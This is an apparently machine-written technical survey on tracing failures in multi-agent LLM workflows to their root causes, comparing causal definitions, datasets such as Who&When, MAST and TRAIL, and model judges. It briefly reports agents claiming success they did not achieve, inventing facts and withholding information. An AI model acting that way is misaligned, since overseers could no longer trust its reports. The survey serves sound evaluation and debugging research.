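# Tracing failures to their root causes in platform-orchestrated multi-agent LLM systems: taxonomies, benchmarks and methods

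## Agent platforms, workflows and records of failed runs

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that work on one task and pass messages or results to each other. Each agent is a large language model (LLM), a program that reads and writes text, with an assigned role, instructions and often tools such as web search. Low-code platforms let people build these systems by connecting ready-made parts on a screen. When a run fails, the developer has to find which part caused the failure, when it went wrong and what defect needs repair. That defect, the root cause, may lie many steps before anyone notices trouble. Researchers have begun to measure how well people and models can trace it.

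### What the platforms do

Dify, Coze and n8n are three such platforms. Dify's product page, *Workflow Studio*, describes a shared canvas for model calls, document search, tools, code and human approval. Coze is ByteDance's no-code platform for people with little programming experience; the university thesis *Exploring the power of Coze’s no-code platform* describes building a language tutor on it. n8n connects apps and services into automated workflows and, according to Wix's *About n8n Integration*, has a built-in AI agent.

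On all three platforms, the user places and connects nodes, which are the units of a workflow, and the platform runs the result. Dify and Coze display the workflow as a directed acyclic graph, meaning boxes joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier box. They store it as a structured text file and execute it node by node, according to *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can build workflows from a written request. *CHATDIFY* (Fan and Ma, 2026), a system that writes Dify workflows automatically, represents a workflow as a triple, *W* = (*N*, *E*, *Θ*), where *N* is the set of nodes, *E* the connections between them and *Θ* the settings of each node, such as its prompt. A defect can be in any of these, and an error in one node can break every node after it.

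Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Failure Root Causes in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Systems*, sort the nodes into six families:

- Start and end nodes take in the request and return the result.
- LLM and agent nodes send a prompt to a language model.
- Knowledge nodes search a store of documents and pass the relevant text to a later model node.
- Logic and control nodes choose a branch, repeat an operation or merge paths.
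- Code and template nodes reshape data, for instance with a short Python script.
- Tool and integration nodes call outside services.

The families overlap a little in practice. An if/else node picks a branch by a fixed rule, while a question classifier uses a language model, so routing can fail because the model misinterprets a sentence. n8n's *What agents do* contrasts a chain, which follows a fixed sequence of calls, with an agent, which uses a language model to choose its next action. A single agent node may run several times in one execution, first to set up, then to call a tool, then to assess the tool's response. One node can therefore leave several steps in the record, where a step is one action by one agent or node.

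Ma and colleagues also distinguish five ways of arranging nodes, each with its own weak point.

| Structure | How the work flows | Where it tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | Each node's output is the next node's input | Early mistakes carry through to the end |
| Parallel | Several nodes handle subtasks at once and a later node merges the results | The merged results may be inconsistent |
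| Branching | A condition or the type of task selects the path | Faulty conditions, or mismatched dependencies between branches |
| Looping | Steps repeat until a stopping condition holds | Endless or redundant repetition |
| Hybrid | A mixture of the above | Errors are harder to trace |

Dify allows loops while keeping the graph acyclic by putting the repeated steps inside a single node. An iteration node, for example, has its own inner canvas.

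Much of the earlier research on agent failures used systems that were not built on agent platforms. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failed runs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five specialised agents, including one for browsing the web and one for local files. They also used CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each task and gives the members names, prompts and tools. In these systems one agent acts at a time, and the order of turns is decided during the conversation. A platform user sets the order in advance, so an investigator can see which node feeds which. But the fault may also lie in a condition or a missing connection rather than in anything an agent wrote.

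### When a run counts as a failure

The most obvious failure is an interruption, in which the run stops before it produces a result. Ma and colleagues count every interrupted run as failed. But a node can fail without interrupting the run. In Dify, for example, developers can choose whether a node that hits an error stops, returns a default value or hands over to a recovery branch. A default value can make a crash look like ordinary data.

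If the run finishes and the task has a reference answer (often called the ground truth), the check compares the output with that answer. Ma and colleagues require an exact match or, for program code, a pass on a set of tests. A finished run can easily fail this check. In Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, the best model's workflows passed the format and logic checks 80.17% of the time but gave acceptable output in only 60.20% of test cases. Wang, Li and colleagues point out in *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) that an agent may also reason from invented facts, complete its run without interruption and return a wrong answer.

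For tasks with no single right answer, such as travel plans and market reports, Ma and colleagues used four models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek and Gemini. An output passed if a majority found it valid. Under the stated rule, a two–two tie is a failure, and ties may not be rare. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which tested models on grading against written criteria, four judges split evenly on 7.4% to 22.9% of the items, depending on the dataset.

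Adding judges helps less than expected because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-model panel is equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

If a judge passes a failed run, the failure never enters the dataset used to study root causes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined runs in which an agent reports success without having achieved it. On one of its two benchmarks, no judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of true from false success. Giving a judge the full task specification made almost no difference. The judges took long, complex sequences of tool calls as a sign of completion, whether or not any call had changed anything. Comparing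 the final state of a database with the intended one avoids this error, but *Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that it cannot show where the run went wrong.

If a judge marks a successful run as failed, annotators will look for the cause of a failure that never happened. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists several reasons judges make this mistake. For example, a judge may rely on the last screenshot and overlook earlier evidence, or the agent may have changed a setting that no screenshot shows. Still, the best judges in that study correctly judged 88.3% to 95.1% of runs on five sets of phone tasks. Model judges are usable on some tasks and poor on others, so humans need to check their verdicts on the tasks in any dataset that depends on them.

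### A travel plan that breaks a time limit

AgentFail, Ma and colleagues' dataset of Dify and Coze failures, includes a run in which a travel planner's final plan breaks a time limit. Seven nodes earlier, a planning agent had split the task into parts, and its prompt gave no constraints for the split.

The broken time limit is the visible symptom, the fault is located in the planning agent's node, and the root cause is the constraints missing from that node's prompt. A developer who looked only at the last node might tell it to shorten the plan. That could fix this trip's plan, but the planning agent would keep splitting later requests just as badly. Adding the missing constraints to its prompt removes the root cause.

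Researchers often ask who was responsible for a failure, when it happened and why. Failure attribution answers who and when, but those answers alone don't determine the repair. If a planning agent splits a task badly, for example, its prompt may have left out the constraints, its model may have been too weak for the job, or an earlier node may have sent it garbled input. A better prompt would fix only the first of these problems.

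### What a trace contains

The evidence for diagnosing a failure is the trace, the step-by-step record of one run. Dify's documentation describes three views of it. One shows the final output or error messages, and another shows the original input and system metadata. The third, the tracing view, shows which nodes ran, in what order and for how long, and how data moved between them. The developer can also open any node to see the input and output of its latest run. When a workflow calls another workflow as a tool, the second workflow first appears as a single node, which the developer has to open to see its steps.

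Research datasets record different amounts of this information. Each AgentFail record has the user's query, a log of every node's input and output, the workflow with its prompts, code and tool settings, and the annotators' explanation of the failure. Zhang and colleagues' dataset has the query, the conversation and the annotation, but includes the agents' prompts and tools only for the CaptainAgent systems. In the travel planner example, a reader could see the bad split in a log of outputs but could not confirm from it that the prompt lacked constraints.

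### Agreement and accuracy

People supply the labels that researchers use to score attribution methods, and people disagree. Raw percentage agreement flatters them, since two labellers who guessed would still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a model judge and human annotators agreed on 89% of verdicts, but kappa was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can be used with more than two labellers and with missing labels. Either figure is informative only if the labels were made before the labellers conferred, because it will always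 be 1 after they have resolved every disagreement.

Two measures score a method against the labels. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs for which the method names the labelled agent, and step-level accuracy is the share for which it names the labelled step. Naming the step is harder. If an agent acts at steps 2, 5 and 9 and the labelled step is 5, a method that answers "step 9" has the right agent but the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) stresses that the two scores need not rise and fall together.

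Both scores are hard to interpret without the length of the log. Zhang and colleagues report that random guessing found the labelled step in 19.06% of the CaptainAgent runs, which have at most 10 steps, and in 4.16% of the Magentic-One runs, which have up to 130. A step-level score of 15% would be worse than guessing on the short logs and more than three times as good on the long ones. Their random baselines for identifying the agent are 29.10% and 12.00%, respectively. The 12.00% figure looks odd and is best treated as rough, because a uniform guess among at most five agents should be right about 20% of the time or more.

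Zhang and colleagues also report step-level accuracy with a tolerance, which counts an answer as correct if it is within a few steps of the label. They apply it only to Magentic-One, because a tolerance of five steps either way covers eleven steps, more than any CaptainAgent log contains.

### Three ways to show a log to a model

Zhang and colleagues tested three basic procedures for using a language model to attribute failures, each with and without the reference answer in the prompt.

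In the all-at-once procedure, the model gets the query and the entire log in one call and returns an agent, a step and a reason. In the step-by-step procedure, it gets the log up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on. Each time it judges whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the solution, and the search ends at the first "yes". In binary search, the model picks the half of the log that more likely contains the mistake, then repeats the choice on that half until one step remains.

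The three methods send very different amounts of text to the model. For a log of 64 equally long steps, the all-at-once method sends 64 steps in one call, and binary search sends 126 over six calls. The step-by-step method resends the growing log each time, so it sends 2,080 steps over 64 calls if the model flags no error before the end. On the Magentic-One logs, the measured averages were 17,106 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for all-at-once, 34,659 for binary search and 87,720 for step-by-step.

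The step-by-step and whole-log methods also differ in how much of the log the model has read when it decides. A model working step by step would judge the travel planner's task split before any time limit had been broken, and the split might look reasonable. Wrongly flagging an early step is just as damaging, because the search ends there. A model given the whole log can connect the broken limit to the split, but it has to pick one step out of a long text.

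Binary search falls between the all-at-once and step-by-step methods, and Zhang and colleagues describe it in two incompatible ways. In their prompt, the model gets the whole current segment and picks the half that contains the error. In their pseudocode, it gets only the first half and decides whether an error is in it, which hides later consequences much as step-by-step does. The measured token use, about twice that of all-at-once, fits the prompt better. In either version, the model can't recover from a wrong choice because it never returns to the half it discarded.

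## What counts as the root cause of a failure

An accuracy score measures how often a method's answers match the labels, and the labels depend on what the researchers mean by a cause. Two datasets of failed runs, Who&When and TraceElephant, define the cause differently, so the same run can be blamed on different agents. Both definitions also allow only one step as the cause, which makes them a poor fit for failures that need two repairs.

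### The earliest decisive error

Zhang and colleagues, who built Who&When, ask whether correcting a mistake would have saved the run. Let *τ* be a failed run in which agent *i* makes a mistake at step *t*. Replace that action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and call the new run *τ*′. The mistake is a decisive error if the new run succeeds:

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0; otherwise Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0

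Here *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If a run has several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues take the earliest as the cause:

(*i*⋆, *t*⋆) = the pair with the smallest *t* among all pairs with Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1

Exactly one agent acts at each step in their model, so the step also settles the agent.

The formula resembles the but-for test in law, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies that test to agents that make a series of decisions. It allows a cause to be a set of actions, provided that changing only part of the set would not have changed the outcome. Zhang and colleagues test one action at a time, which keeps the label simple but means that a failed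 run may have no decisive error. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which uses a similar definition, names a decisive step only for runs that have one.

Before applying the formula, an annotator has to decide which actions were mistakes and what the right action would have been. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that these questions often have several reasonable answers. In its opening example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they blame different steps. Expert annotators in the study disagreed on the step in up to about 60% of cases. Some of this disagreement may come from the open instructions, which gave them no shared rule for what a correct run looks like, but a stricter rule would only have hidden that both strategies can work.

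### What happens after the corrected step

The definition is weakest in how it specifies the later steps of the corrected run *τ*′. Zhang and colleagues write that these are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which, taken literally, makes almost any early mistake decisive.

Suppose an agent misspells a city's name at step 2 and corrects it at step 3, and a different agent makes a fatal arithmetic error at step 20. If we correct the spelling and then make every later action correct, the arithmetic error disappears too, and the run succeeds. Under the formula, the misspelling is therefore a decisive error and, as the earliest one, the cause of the failure. The definition then amounts to "the first mistake", although Zhang and colleagues note that many mistakes do not lead to failure.

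The alternative is to correct one action and let the same agents continue from there. *Who Broke the System?* does this, as does *ReCast* (2026), which ranks the steps of a failed run by how likely each is to be the cause. Under this approach, correcting the misspelling doesn't prevent the failure, because the arithmetic error still happens at step 20. The drawback is that the answer depends on how well the other agents perform. An early mistake may be ruled out as the root cause only because a later agent would have made the run fail anyway.

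The Who&When labels do not settle which reading applies. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of diagnosing failures from traces, examines a run labeled as failing because a web-browsing agent could not open some documents at step 3. *AgentRx* rejects this as the cause because the agent later recovered. Zhang and colleagues' written guideline for annotators also makes severity a criterion. If several agents made mistakes, the annotator must choose the agent with the most serious one, and then a step by that agent. A serious error at step 9 could therefore be chosen over a smaller but decisive error by another agent at step 4.

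*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by separating the origin of a failure from its decisive step. The origin is the earliest deviation that led to the failure, whether or not correcting it would have been enough to prevent the failure. When the paper compares its origins with the Who&When labels, it counts an origin as a disagreement only if it comes after the labelled step.

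### When failure becomes inevitable

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the paper that introduces TraceElephant, look for the moment at which the run was lost. Let *h*ₜ be the run up to and including step *t*, and let *C*(*h*ₜ) be the set of feasible ways to continue it. The failure step is

*t*⋆ = min { *t* : Ω(*h*ₜ followed by *c*) = 0 for every *c* in *C*(*h*ₜ) }

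Ω is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reverse of *Z*. The formula gives the earliest step after which every continuation fails. The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

Chen and colleagues add the rule that if a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent fails to catch it. In their example, an agent invents a fact at step *t*, and a verifier that should catch it at step *t* + 2 misses it. They attribute the failure to the verifier.

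Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the root cause of the same run's failure is the fact the agent invented at step *t*. The invention and the missed check are both decisive errors, because the run would have succeeded if the agent had reported the true fact or if the verifier had caught the invented one, and the earliest decisive error counts as the root cause. A diagnostic method that answered "the verifier, step *t* + 2" would therefore be right on TraceElephant and wrong on Who&When, for both the agent and the step.

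If later actions are adjusted to be correct, Zhang and colleagues' definition picks the first decisive error and Chen and colleagues' definition picks the last. Suppose failure becomes inevitable at step 12. The run could still succeed until then, so correcting any mistake up to and including step 12, along with everything after it, would rescue the run, but correcting only later mistakes would not. The decisive errors are therefore all the mistakes up to and including step 12.

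### What "every continuation" means for random agents

A language model usually picks its next words at random from weighted options, so almost any text has a tiny chance of appearing. Even after a string of bad steps, the last agent might ignore everything before it and produce the right answer by chance. Strictly speaking, failure therefore becomes inevitable only at the last step of nearly every run.

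Removing the randomness creates the opposite problem. If each agent always gives the same response to the same input, a run can continue in only one way from any point, so the failure was inevitable from step 1. "Feasible" must therefore mean something narrower than "possible" and broader than "what these agents would have done". The role rule provides part of the definition, since under it a rescue is feasible if some agent had the job of carrying it out.

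Another option is to treat a run as lost once its chance of success falls below a threshold, say 5%. Suppose the chance after each of five steps is 60%, 30%, 4%, 1% and 0%. A 5% threshold puts the failure at step 3, but requiring the chance to reach zero puts it at step 5. A run that falls below 5% can still recover through a lucky search, so crossing the threshold does not make failure inevitable. Chen and colleagues' formula has no threshold, so their annotators had to judge what counted as a real chance of recovery.

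Randomness also weakens the test for a decisive error. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed runs with no repairs and the model's randomness setting at zero. The same failure came back only 67.97% of the time. If someone corrects a step and the next run succeeds, the correction may have worked, or the agents may have behaved differently by chance.

Rerunning the system many times with a correction would give a reliable success rate, but it wouldn't show whether the original run would have succeeded with that correction. Suppose that after the correction, the next agent has a 50% chance of choosing the right tool. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain that determining whether it would have chosen correctly in the original run requires an assumption about how the same randomness would have affected its choice given a different input. Two causal models can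 fit all the observed behaviour equally well and still give different answers.

### A four-step example

The following hypothetical case has two early mistakes and a missed check. A user asks for the total price of a hotel stay and a flight. The hotel costs €300 and the flight €200, so the right answer is €500.

1. The hotel agent reports €360.
2. The flight agent, which does not see the hotel price, reports €250.
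3. An adding agent correctly adds the two figures and gets €610.
4. A verifier approves €610 without opening the booking pages. Its prompt tells it to check both prices there and correct the total if necessary.

Assume that in a rerun each agent repeats its mistake unless someone corrects it.

| Steps corrected | Total returned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | €610 | Failure |
| 1 | €550 | Failure |
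| 2 | €560 | Failure |
| 4 | €500 | Success |
| 1 and 2 | €500 | Success |
| 1 and 4 | €500 | Success |
| 2 and 4 | €500 | Success |
| 1, 2 and 4 | €500 | Success |

Step 3 is missing from the table because the adding agent made no mistake. But the run would have succeeded if that agent had announced €500 instead of the correct sum, €610, so it would count as a cause under a but-for test that allowed any replacement. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by restricting their definition to mistakes.

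| Definition | Steps that qualify | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error, with later actions made correct | 1, 2 and 4 | Hotel agent, step 1 |
| Earliest decisive error, with the same agents carrying on | 4 | Verifier, step 4 |
| Earliest inevitable failure, with the role rule | 4 | Verifier, step 4 |
| Smallest sets of repairs | 4 alone, or 1 and 2 together | Verifier, or both price agents |

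The two readings of the decisive-error definition give different answers here, and one of them gives the same answer as the inevitability definition. So knowing which dataset a label comes from is not enough to know what the label means.

Some automated tools combine several definitions in a single instruction. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a model to find the root cause, without which the run could have succeeded, and to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates. The prompt also refers to errors that made recovery unlikely. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) has its model trace bad data back to the earliest step, but break ties by choosing the first point that blocks recovery. In the hotel example, the earliest error is at step 1 and recovery remains possible until step 4, so these criteria point to different steps.

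Without the verifier, if the other agents carry on, correcting either price leaves the other one wrong, so the run has no decisive error and the formula returns nothing. The inevitability definition places the root cause at step 1, because nobody will check the hotel price. It therefore blames only the hotel agent, although the flight agent made the same kind of mistake. Strictly speaking, even this failure is not inevitable, because the flight agent could report €140 and make the total right by accident.

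### Joint causes and the smallest set of repairs

Mistakes can jointly cause a failure in two ways. In the first, they cause it only in combination, as a wrong price and the missed check do in the hotel example, so correcting the check is enough. In the second, each mistake is enough to cause the failure. Once the verifier has missed the two wrong prices, either one would make the total wrong, so a repair that leaves the verifier unchanged has to correct both prices.

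A single label cannot express this difference, but a list of repairs can. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, define what they call the minimal repair family. For a set *S* of corrected events, let *R*(*S*) be 1 if the run then succeeds and 0 if it fails. The family is

*F* = { *S* : *R*(*S*) = 1, and *R*(*T*) = 0 for every smaller set *T* contained in *S* }

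In the hotel example, *F* contains {4} and {1, 2}. The set {1, 4} also repairs the run, but it is not minimal because correcting step 4 alone is enough. A set is minimal if it contains no superfluous steps, so *F* can include both one-step and two-step repairs.

To allow for randomness, Li and colleagues repeat each rerun and set *R*(*S*) to 1 only if a minimum share of the repeats succeeds. In their trial with real language models, two successes out of three were enough. A different minimum could change the family, so the result here also depends on a threshold.

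Testing one event at a time cannot find repairs like {1, 2}. In Li and colleagues' simulated workflows, it failed in all 30 cases where two messages both needed correcting. But a log of 130 steps, about the longest in Who&When, has 8,385 possible pairs, and testing each pair may take several reruns. Li and colleagues reduce the number by testing only pairs of messages from different agents, where neither message feeds into the other and a later step uses both. Their method therefore leaves out joint repairs in which one faulty message helped produce the other.

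The literature uses "AND" for opposite situations. Li and colleagues use it for cases in which both events need repair, whereas *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses "AND-failure" for a failure that occurs only if both steps go wrong, so repairing either one is enough.

### Cause as a change in the chance of success

A probabilistic definition replaces the question of whether a step caused the failure with the question of how much it changed the odds. Suppose each price agent in the hotel example is right 80% of the time. The verifier always accepts a correct total and corrects a wrong one half the time. Before step 1, the chance of success is

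0.8 × 0.8 + (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.82

Once the hotel agent reports the wrong price, only the verifier can prevent the run from failing, so the chance of success falls by 32 percentage points to 50%. The flight agent's mistake leaves it at 50% because the total was already going to be wrong. The verifier's approval then lowers it to zero. If the flight agent had gone first, its mistake would have caused the 32-point drop and the hotel agent's would have caused none. The measure handles randomness well, but it treats two equivalent mistakes differently depending on which came first.

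Shah estimates a step's effect by redrawing it from the same model, letting the run continue, and repeating this many times. A naive version of this method can credit a step for successes it did not cause. In the example, redrawing the flight agent's step while keeping the wrong hotel price leads to success in half the new runs. The flight price cannot correct the total, but the verifier gets another chance to catch the error. Redrawing the adding agent's step has the same effect.

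Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference, called the point of commitment. In the example this is step 4. The rule resembles the inevitability definition, but it uses measured success rates instead of a claim about every continuation. Because it picks the latest such step, it can miss an early mistake that made the rescue necessary.

Blame can also be divided. Shah does this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each mistake's contribution over every order in which the mistakes could be added to a correct run. In the hotel example, the three mistakes can be added in six orders. The missed check turns success into failure in four of them, and each wrong price does so in one. The verifier therefore gets 2/3 of the blame and each price agent gets 1/6.

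Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss an older measure, by Chockler and Halpern, that gives a different result. Under this measure, an agent's degree of responsibility is the largest share its actions make up of any minimal cause. The verifier's mistake is a complete cause by itself, so the verifier scores 1. Each price agent contributes one action to a two-action cause, so it scores 1/2. These scores total 2 because they measure how close each agent came to controlling the outcome, whereas the Shapley values divide a single failure among the agents.

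### The faulty step and the defect behind it

All these definitions involve changing an action within one run, but a lasting repair changes the workflow, for example by editing an agent's prompt. Suppose the travel planner's hotel agent reported €360 because its prompt does not tell it to leave out an optional breakfast. To test that diagnosis, a developer would add the instruction and check whether the error became rarer over many requests.

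A defect in a prompt can even prevent a rerun from identifying the faulty step. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe an assassin who poisons a victim's water and who would do it one step later if the water were not yet poisoned. Undoing the first poisoning does not save the victim. Similarly, an agent with a bad prompt may repeat an error on its next turn after someone corrects its output once. The rerun then fails, so the original step does not count as decisive. For workflow maintainers, a mistake that returns after every correction is good evidence of a defect in the agent's design.

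Other defects leave no faulty action to replace. For example, if a workflow has no node for checking prices, no step in the trace will show a missed check. *DoVer* (2025) is a debugging system that tests a diagnosis by editing the planning agent's messages. It has limited ability to repair failures caused by missing capabilities, because editing a message cannot give an agent a tool it lacks. Chen and colleagues observe that many failures stem from the design of the whole system, so a run may still fail after someone corrects the right step.

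Causing a failure is also different from being responsible for it. In another of Triantafyllou and colleagues' examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine. If the assassin's choice is held fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's action is a cause of the death under a well-known definition by Halpern and Pearl. Triantafyllou and colleagues reject this conclusion because the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. An early agent in a workflow can look responsible for the same reason if the analysis doesn't account for how later agents would have responded to a different message.

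*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, warns that researchers often conflate where a failure appears, what triggered it and who is responsible for it. In the hotel example, the failure appears in the final total, the wrong prices triggered it, and the verifier was responsible for stopping it.

That last judgement depends on the verifier's prompt. If the prompt had said only "check the arithmetic", the verifier would have done its job by approving €610, because the sum was correct. Opening the booking pages would still have prevented the failure, but no agent had that duty. Under Chen and colleagues' role rule, the hotel agent would then be to blame instead, and the defect to repair may be the missing price check. A trace that records only outputs would contain the same four messages under either prompt, so a reader could not tell which agent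 to blame.

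## Failure taxonomies built by reading traces

An annotator who has picked the step to blame still needs a name for what went wrong there. Researchers get these names by reading traces, noting each kind of faulty behaviour and arranging these failure modes in a taxonomy. Many such taxonomies now exist, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combines 27 benchmark, taxonomy and audit papers into another. Several later papers start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which is also the best documented example of a taxonomy built by reading traces.

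### From notes on a trace to a list of modes

The method comes from grounded theory, an approach to social research that derives categories from the material instead of from a theory chosen beforehand. It begins with open coding, in which a reader goes through a trace and writes a short note wherever something goes wrong, such as "asks for the same file again". The reader compares each new note with the earlier ones, merges notes that describe the same behaviour and splits any that cover two. The reader continues until further traces reveal nothing new, a point researchers call saturation.

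A list of failure types that makes sense to its author may be useless to anyone else, so several people independently apply the definitions to the same traces. Where they disagree, they rewrite the definitions and try again.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) reports that six experts read 150 traces to build MAST. Three annotators then applied the first draft of the taxonomy to five traces, but their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.24. They redefined, merged, split, added and deleted failure modes until they agreed on all five traces. Kappa rose to 0.92 on five new traces and was 0.84 on another five. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of these two rounds.

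That figure comes from only ten traces and three people who had just worked through the definitions together. A developer who uses the list without that preparation will probably agree with them less often.

The list of failure modes also changed considerably. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, used four annotators and had 18 modes in four categories. The final version has 14 modes in three categories.

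Saturation holds only for the kinds of system whose traces the researchers read. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that settle on a midpoint when trying to agree on a probability, and finds no single MAST mode that fits. It picks mode 2.4 as the closest, describing it as agents holding different interpretations of the same target. MAST defines mode 2.4 as information withholding, so the code appears to have different meanings in the two papers.

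### The fourteen modes of MAST

| Group | Mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | 1.1 Disobeying the task specification | Agents break a constraint or requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | 1.2 Disobeying the role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | 1.3 Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo completed steps | 15.7% |
| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
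| | 1.5 Unawareness of termination conditions | Agents carry on because they do not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason | 2.2% |
| | 2.2 Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | 2.3 Task derailment | Agents drift away from the task's goal | 7.4% |
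| | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent keeps back something the others need | 0.8% |
| | 2.5 Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards a colleague's message or advice | 1.9% |
| | 2.6 Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met its goal | 6.2% |
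| | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place but passes a faulty result | 9.1% |

The shares come from MAST-Data, a collection of 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems. They add up to 100%, so each is a share of all the labels, and the 15.7% for step repetition is not the share of runs in which agents repeated steps. An older set of group shares (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%) still appears, for example in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), with the groups in the same order.

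Cemri and colleagues had o1, an OpenAI model, label most of these traces, using a prompt that contained the definitions and some worked examples. Against human labels, o1 had 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. Chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, because most modes are absent from most traces. The model is probably accurate enough to separate the common modes from the rare ones, but its mistakes alone could double the share of a mode with 0.8% of the labels or reduce it almost to zero.

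In one of the paper's examples, a supervisor agent asks a phone agent to log in to an account. According to the login tool's documentation, the username must be a phone number, but the phone agent does not tell the supervisor this. The supervisor keeps supplying the wrong username, never asks what the tool requires, and marks the task as failed after several attempts. MAST allows this failure to be labeled both as the phone agent withholding information and as the supervisor failing to ask for clarification.

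That is convenient for the annotator, who does not have to choose between the two agents as a Who&When annotator would. But MAST labels don't help the developer much in choosing a fix. The phone agent could report the login requirements whenever an attempt fails, the supervisor could ask for them, or the supervisor's prompt could state them from the start. The labels also apply to the whole trace, so they show that an agent withheld information but not at which step.

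### TRAIL and the marking of every error

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) attach each error to a span, which is one recorded operation in the trace, such as a model call or a tool call. The annotator also picks a category for the error, copies out the evidence, describes the problem and rates its impact as low, medium or high. The dataset has 148 traces, each of which took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate.

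The traces come from two systems. In one, a manager agent and a search agent answer questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants. In the other, a single agent writes and runs code to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues.

TRAIL has more than 20 categories in three areas, including these:

| Area | Categories |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Invented facts, invented tool results, poor information retrieval, misread tool output, misunderstood problem, wrong choice of tool, formatting errors, instruction non-compliance |
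| Planning and coordination | Context handling failures, resource abuse (such as repeated tool calls), goal deviation, task orchestration errors |
| System execution | Wrong tool definitions, bad environment setup, rate limits, authentication errors, service errors, missing resources, resource exhaustion, timeouts |

The execution categories cover faults that MAST has no failure mode for, such as an expired password or a service that is down. These faults matter on a platform such as n8n, where many nodes do little except call outside services.

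TRAIL's annotators found 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per trace, in 575 of the 1,987 spans. Many of these errors did no harm. In one trace, an agent that meant to print the first 20 entries of a file listing printed the first 20 characters, one per line, and the annotator rated the impact as low. In *Aegis* (2025), by contrast, annotators marked only the first unsuccessful subtask in each of 142 failed traces and skipped errors that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome. This makes *Aegis* labels closer to root causes, while TRAIL records are more useful for finding recurring mistakes across many runs. Even so, the first failed subtask may not contain the defect.

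Formatting errors and instruction non-compliance make up 353 of the 841 errors, about 42%. The share is this high partly because the researchers gave the agent extra rules in the SWE-bench runs, such as a limit on output length, to provoke errors.

### Scores on TRAIL in 2025 and 2026

The strictest TRAIL score is joint accuracy, which requires both the right span and the right category. At release, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the SWE-bench traces. Length accounted for much of the difficulty. The average trace was about 287,000 tokens for GAIA and 617,000 for SWE-bench, and three of the eight models could not process the SWE-bench set at all.

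Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, got far better results by splitting up the work. Their system judges each model call and tool call separately, then runs a few checks on each agent's overall behaviour, such as whether it kept repeating calls.

| Method | Joint accuracy, GAIA | Joint accuracy, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once | 18.3% | 5.0% |
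| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, separate spans plus agent-level checks | 61.6% | 63.8% |

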